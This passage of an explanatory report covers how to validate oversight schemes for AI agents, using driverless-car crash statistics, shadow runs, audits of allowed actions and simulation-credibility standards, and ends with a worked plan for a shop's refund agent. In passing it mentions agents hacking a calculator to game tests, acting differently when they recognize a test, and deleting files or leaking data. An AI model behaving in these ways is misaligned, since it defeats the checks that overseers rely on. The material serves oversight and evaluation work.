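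The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's 82%, even though the two analyses cover different periods and use different methods.

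Most of the work in the IIHS study went into deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving several companies' automated cars were serious enough for a typical driver to report. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower. The count would have had to more than triple for Waymo to look no safer than human drivers.

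The results also differed between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. A company therefore can't assume that the overall 68% reduction will apply in a new city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) divides an earlier part of Waymo's record into 11 types of crash, which makes it easier to see where an advantage comes from.

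In January, before the IIHS study, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answered that nobody knows. That is still a fair answer for deaths. At the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. For crashes with injuries, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in the places they serve. That evidence is of little use for judging other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the others did not publish their driverless mileage.

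Waymo had also used simulation before it had this record. Waymo (2023) cited its reconstructions of fatal crashes and its tests of collision avoidance, together with its first million driverless miles, as evidence that its system could reduce injuries and deaths. The later road results point in the same direction, but they don't show how accurate the simulations were. A reconstruction begins with a crash that a human driver had and tests whether the software would have avoided it. It can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause. The overall rate depends on both:

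driverless crash rate = human crash rate × (1 − share avoided) + rate of new crashes

The total crash rate would fall by 82% if the software avoided 92% of the crashes human drivers have but caused new ones at 10% of the human rate, or if it avoided 82% and caused no new ones. A direct check of the simulation would forecast each type of crash in advance, then compare the forecasts with the same software's later record on the same roads.

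### Conditions that agent oversight meets and lacks

Companies that run AI agents can meet the first condition for common actions, because they can count those actions in their own logs. They can also reweight samples of real traffic. Suppose deletions and payments make up 1% of logged actions. A company could draw half of a test sample from them and half from everything else, then use the weights from the driving example, 0.02 and 1.98. The sample would give a good estimate of how often a checker blocks acceptable deletions, and the weights would keep the oversampling from distorting the overall false-block rate. The company would have to update the weights often, since the mix of agent work has changed substantially within months.

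The frequency of dangerous actions by AI agents is much harder to measure. A crash usually leaves damage that someone notices, but a user may never learn that an agent deleted the wrong file or sent private data to the wrong person. A company can't weight these cases correctly unless it can find them in its logs. There is also no established rate at which human employees make the same mistakes, so agent developers have no equivalent of the benchmark of 4.06 crashes per million miles.

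Agent tests are further from meeting the second condition than driving simulations are. A road has a limited number of lanes and nearby vehicles, and Feng and colleagues still left out the weather. An agent with a command line can write programs that nobody anticipated, and a generator with ten templates can't produce most of them. Sampling from logs helps, but it can't supply an action that no agent has taken yet.

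Matching real behavior is probably the hardest condition to meet. Researchers can compare a simulated car's braking distance with a measurement on a track, but in agent tests the user may be another model, and the agent may act differently because it recognizes the test. Even when OpenAI used real conversations, differences between the simulated environment and the product made its forecast for calculator hacking inaccurate.

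## What a credible validation would contain

To show that simulated rates match real use, someone has to compare them with measurements from the working product. For an oversight scheme, that means publishing the task mix, trying the scheme on live traffic, checking a random sample of the actions it allowed, and letting outsiders repeat the work. The effort ranges from almost none to thousands of hours of review.

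### Publishing the task mix

Suppose that an online shop's agent looks up orders, changes them and issues refunds. In simulation, its oversight scheme escalates 1% of lookups, 10% of order changes and 40% of refunds, and for simplicity it blocks nothing. If the agent takes 20,000 actions a day, the number of escalations depends heavily on the mix:

| Situation | Lookups / order changes / refunds | Escalation rate | Escalations a day |
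|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | 40 / 30 / 30 | 15.4% | 3,080 |
| Ordinary week | 80 / 15 / 5 | 4.3% | 860 |
| After the holidays | 60 / 20 / 20 | 10.6% | 2,120 |
| Product recall | 40 / 10 / 50 | 21.4% | 4,280 |

This table takes almost no work to produce, because the developer already has the rate for each kind of action. The shop can also use it to plan staffing. If reviewers can handle 1,500 escalations a day (7.5% of actions) and order changes stay at 15% of actions, the reviewers will fall behind once refunds exceed about 13%.

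The developer should also publish the number of test cases behind each rate. If the 40% for refunds came from eight escalations in 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 19% to 64%, and the escalation rate during a recall could be from 11% to 33%. A company that considers its real mix of actions a trade secret can still publish the rate for each kind and let customers apply their own mix.

### Shadow runs

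A shadow run records the scheme's decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. It requires one extra check per action and the engineering to store those decisions securely. Because the scheme doesn't block any actions, the existing controls must be adequate on their own. For example, staff might continue to approve every refund by hand.

Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's score for ranking quality was 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients. The initial failure affected nobody's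 treatment because clinicians never saw the predictions.

A shadow run can test a simulated escalation rate in the same way, ideally against a forecast the developer fixed in advance, as OpenAI did with its replays. But an oversight scheme's decisions change what happens next, and a shadow run can't record that. After a real block, an agent might try three similar actions and receive three more blocks. Or it might give up, and 40 later actions in the log would never have happened. The share of sessions with at least one block or escalation is more trustworthy than the total number of blocks and escalations, because the scheme wouldn't have changed anything in a session before its first intervention. Even that share could change once users learn that the scheme is active and adjust their requests.

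Measuring these reactions requires enforcing the scheme for a random group of users and comparing that group with the rest. If the scheme would step in during 20% of sessions in the shadow run, about 1,100 independent sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%.

### Auditing the actions a scheme allowed

A shadow run shows how often a scheme would block or escalate, but not how often it would be wrong. Suppose that in one month a scheme allows 990,000 actions and stops 10,000, by blocking or escalating them. Reviewers check all 10,000 and find that 80 were dangerous. The miss rate still depends on a number that nobody has measured:

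| Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 80 | 320 | 80% |

The company's review records would be identical in all three cases. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, so nobody finds the patients the test missed.

The remedy is to review a large random sample of allowed actions. Even if 320 allowed actions were dangerous, they would be only about one in 3,100, and a review of 1,000 would have a 72% chance of finding none. If reviewers check 150,000 and find none, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of about 1 in 50,000 on the share that are dangerous. At that limit, about 20 of the 990,000 allowed actions would be dangerous, a miss rate of 20%. At one minute per action and $40 an hour, the review would take 2,500 hours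 and cost $100,000.

Reviewing more of the riskier actions can reduce this work considerably. Suppose that 5% of allowed actions, such as payments and deletions, can do serious harm, and that technical restrictions prevent the other 95% from doing any. If reviewers check 7,500 actions from the risky group and find none dangerous, the rate of dangerous actions is at most 1 in 2,500 in that group, or 1 in 50,000 across all allowed actions. They might check another 3,000 from the safe group to confirm that the restrictions work. The total is 10,500 reviews instead of 150,000.

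The saving comes from the restrictions, not from the statistics. On their own, 3,000 clean reviews only limit the rate of dangerous actions in the safe group to 1 in 1,000. If the company had no other reason to trust that group, its overall limit would also be about 1 in 1,000. Under the same reweighting that researchers use for driverless cars, each dangerous action found in the safe group represents about 314 actions, compared with 6.6 for each one found in the risky group.

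These limits assume that reviewers recognize every dangerous action they see. If they recognize a share s, the upper limit becomes

limit = 3 / (n × s)

With s at 50%, 150,000 clean reviews support a limit of 1 in 25,000. The true value of s could be much lower, because an audit of allowed actions includes only the dangers that the scheme missed, which people may also find hard to spot. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the checker had allowed. If auditors did no better, the limit would rise to 1 in 2,500. Auditors should do better, since they have more time and can often see what an action led to, but the company has to measure s with planted tests instead of assuming it.

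Reviewers also mistake some safe actions for dangerous ones. If they do this for one safe action in 1,000, they will raise about 150 false alarms in 150,000 reviews, so a second person should check every action they flag.

### Who runs the test

A developer who writes both the scheme and the test tasks will probably test for dangers the scheme was built to catch. Noyan's permission rules, for example, blocked nothing that a classifier based on the same invented policy had allowed. Outsiders should therefore write at least some of the tasks. They should also choose which actions to audit, and label the results, though the company usually holds the traffic they would need.

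*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports several reasons companies can't simply hand over their logs. The logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Removing names doesn't always make the logs anonymous, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can still identify its user.

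An auditor could work inside the company's systems instead:

1. The company lists all the month's actions and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a record.
2. The auditor then picks records at random.
3. Reviewers working for the auditor read those records on the company's computers, with codes in place of customers' names.
4. Only the totals leave the building.

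The fingerprint prevents the company from removing an embarrassing record after the auditor has picked it. It can't reveal records that the company left out from the start, so the auditor should also compare the list with an outside count, such as the number of refunds at the shop's payment processor. Each customer needs the same code in every record, because the danger may be that a refund went to the wrong person.

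A neutral body could also hold the data. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a testing service that works this way. Data owners submit datasets that nobody else can see, developers submit AI models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. This approach would suit a permission checker better than a whole agent, because a checker can judge recorded actions while an agent needs live tools. The service is still small; it started with three tests and results from one model. Its datasets would also need regular replacement as agents' work changes.

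### Standards for trusting a simulation

Engineers in other fields already have rules for how much evidence a simulation needs. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, considers how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how far the decision depends on the simulation. Each has five levels. Together they determine whether a project is a clear candidate for following the whole standard:

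| Other evidence available | Influence of the simulation | Consequences that call for the whole standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Controlling | Moderate or worse |
| Ample data from similar systems, none from the real one | Significant | Significant or worse |
| Limited data from the real system, ample data from similar ones | Moderate | Catastrophic |
| Some data from the real system | Minor | None; managers decide in the worst cases |

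With evidence from real use, the simulation therefore doesn't have to be as good. A shop that has completed a long shadow run can accept a cruder simulator than one that has only simulated its agent. The shop would also have to reassess how much harm the agent could do whenever it gets a new tool, since an agent that could only look up orders becomes much more dangerous when it can issue refunds.

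NASA also rates the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 4. For validation, a simulation that nobody has compared with measurements scores at most 1. A score of 4 requires good agreement with the real system, in its real environment, across its full range of operation and for every output. OpenAI's replay forecasts would probably score 2. They agreed well with real use for some kinds of misbehavior, but a score of 3 requires agreement on all the important ones, and the real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

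The standard advises against combining these ratings into a single score. This is good advice for oversight schemes too, because excellent record-keeping can't make up for never having compared the simulation with real use. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on AI models to the accompanying handbook.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies similar reasoning to medical devices. The process starts with defining the question the simulation should help answer and the context in which people will use it. The next step is to assess model risk, which StarFish Medical, an engineering consultancy, describes as having two parts: how much the simulation contributes to the answer, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

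The standard is harder to apply to agents because it implicitly assumes, as *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) points out, that developers can check a simulation against controlled bench tests. A manufacturer can bend an implant on a machine until it breaks, but there is no such test of how a customer will react to a refused refund. The closest equivalent is enforcing the scheme for a random group of users. The US Food and Drug Administration extended the ASME approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers only models based on physics or other first principles. It therefore does not cover a language model that plays a customer, although the principle of matching the evidence to the stakes still applies.

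### Official guidance on AI evaluation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring realistic tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must test their models in ways that match the expected context of use and keep the models from underperforming or deceiving the testers. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that independent outsiders must evaluate the models, unless a company can't find a qualified evaluator or shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

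The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. According to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), these rules apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the AI systems that others build with those models. The company that supplies the shop's model might therefore have to test it realistically under the code, but the shop would not have to validate its refund rules.

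In January 2026, the US agency NIST issued draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks evaluators to state whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy. An escalation rate from simulated customers is a proxy. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation.

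Rao and colleagues, also at NIST, say companies must measure their systems after release as well as before, because pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled environments, which can't account for the dynamics of real use. But when they reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts, they found no trusted standards for post-release measurement. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do about an anomaly.

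International guidance from NAAIMES (2026) also leaves much of this open. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to evaluating agents. A developer can find official support for realistic testing but would still have to decide how many allowed actions to audit and what result is good enough.

### Results for one workflow

READY, a testbed that Scale AI released in September 2026, already follows part of this procedure. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 clinical-audit cases to choose how confident an agent must be for its answer to stand without human review. They then froze that threshold and tested it on 375 other cases. A system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability, measured with the human reviews included, reaches the target.

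This rule is demanding. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, against a target of 76%. It failed because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, choosing thresholds that aimed five percentage points above the target raised the share of systems that qualified from 46% to 95%. Developers should therefore expect a threshold that only just succeeds in simulation to fail on new cases.

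The evidence is weakest on human review, because no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, but also calculated the lowest accuracy at which each system would still qualify. Of the 15 systems that qualified, 12 would still do so if reviewers were right 80% of the time, and none would at 65%. Agents escalate the cases they are least sure about, so reviewers could well be less accurate on these than on ordinary cases.

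The method can reuse saved runs because a reviewer sees the agent's answer only after the agent has finished. If a reviewer could correct the agent during the run, its later actions would change, and the developer would have to run the task again with real or simulated reviewers.

Xue, Chatrath and Zhu state in *Introducing READY* that a result applies only to the agent, workflow and oversight arrangement that were tested. So if the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially, the company must run the agent again. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, it can recalculate the result from its existing records.

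### Cost, privacy and delay

Few small companies could afford a $100,000 audit. They can accept a looser limit for actions where mistakes do little harm and are easily reversed, and use their reviewers' time on actions where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. The agent's supplier could also pool audits from many customers and publish a rate for each kind of action. Each customer would still need a shadow run to learn whether its traffic resembles the pool.

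The privacy objection is more serious, because someone has to read real people's messages. Many companies already review samples of customer calls, so for a shop this is a modest extension, and an audit might cover less than 1% of actions. But some medical or legal records may be off limits to any reviewer. An audit cannot establish a limit for the actions it had to leave out, and the company should say so when it publishes the result.

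Delay can be dangerous. Models change within months, so a slow validation may describe a product that no longer exists. Meanwhile, people continue to approve actions by hand, and Anthropic's experiment suggests they may miss most of the dangers. A company can reduce this harm by switching on the scheme's blocks early while keeping the human approvals. The blocks may annoy users, but they don't let through anything the approvals would have stopped. The company needs much stronger evidence before it removes the approvals, and it can run the audit in the meantime.

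### A specification for the shop's agent

The shop from the first table wants to let its agent change orders and issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, unless the scheme escalates them. Before the validation starts, it writes down these steps and conditions:

| Step | Work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | 300 dangerous refunds and 300 dangerous order changes, each from a separate scenario by outside writers | No misses, for an upper limit of 1% on each kind |
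| Shadow run | Four weeks, or 560,000 actions, while staff approve every refund and order change | Escalation rate for each kind within a fifth of the forecast, and at most 1,500 escalations a day |
| Audit | 940 refunds, 3,750 order changes and 375 lookups that the scheme would have allowed | No serious errors |
| Enforcement trial | The scheme replaces staff approval for a random 10% of customers for two weeks | Share of sessions with an escalation at most a quarter higher than in the shadow run |

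The audit takes place during the shadow run, so no customer depends on the scheme until it has passed. The auditors catch 80% of serious mistakes, as measured with planted errors, and the sample sizes allow for the 20% they miss. At three minutes each, the 5,065 reviews take about 253 hours and cost about $10,000.

The shop accepts a limit of 1 in 250 for refunds because each mistake costs at most $200. The scheme would allow about 16,800 refunds in an ordinary four weeks, so up to 67 could be wrong, costing at most $13,400. The limit for order changes is 1 in 1,000 because a wrong delivery address could send a customer's parcel and personal details to a stranger. The 375 lookups would reveal a fault only if it affects at least 1% of lookups. For rarer leaks, the shop relies on software that limits each lookup to the customer's own account. Engineers test this software separately by trying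 to open other accounts.

A single wrong refund among the 940 would raise the limit to about 1 in 160. The shop would then have to improve the scheme or lower the $200 cap, and audit a fresh sample. If refunds, order changes and lookups all pass and the trial succeeds, the shop can remove the approvals for everyone and continue with a smaller audit each month. If it later hires more reviewers, it would only have to recalculate how many escalations they can handle, but if it replaces the agent's model, it would have to repeat the shadow run, the audit and the trial.
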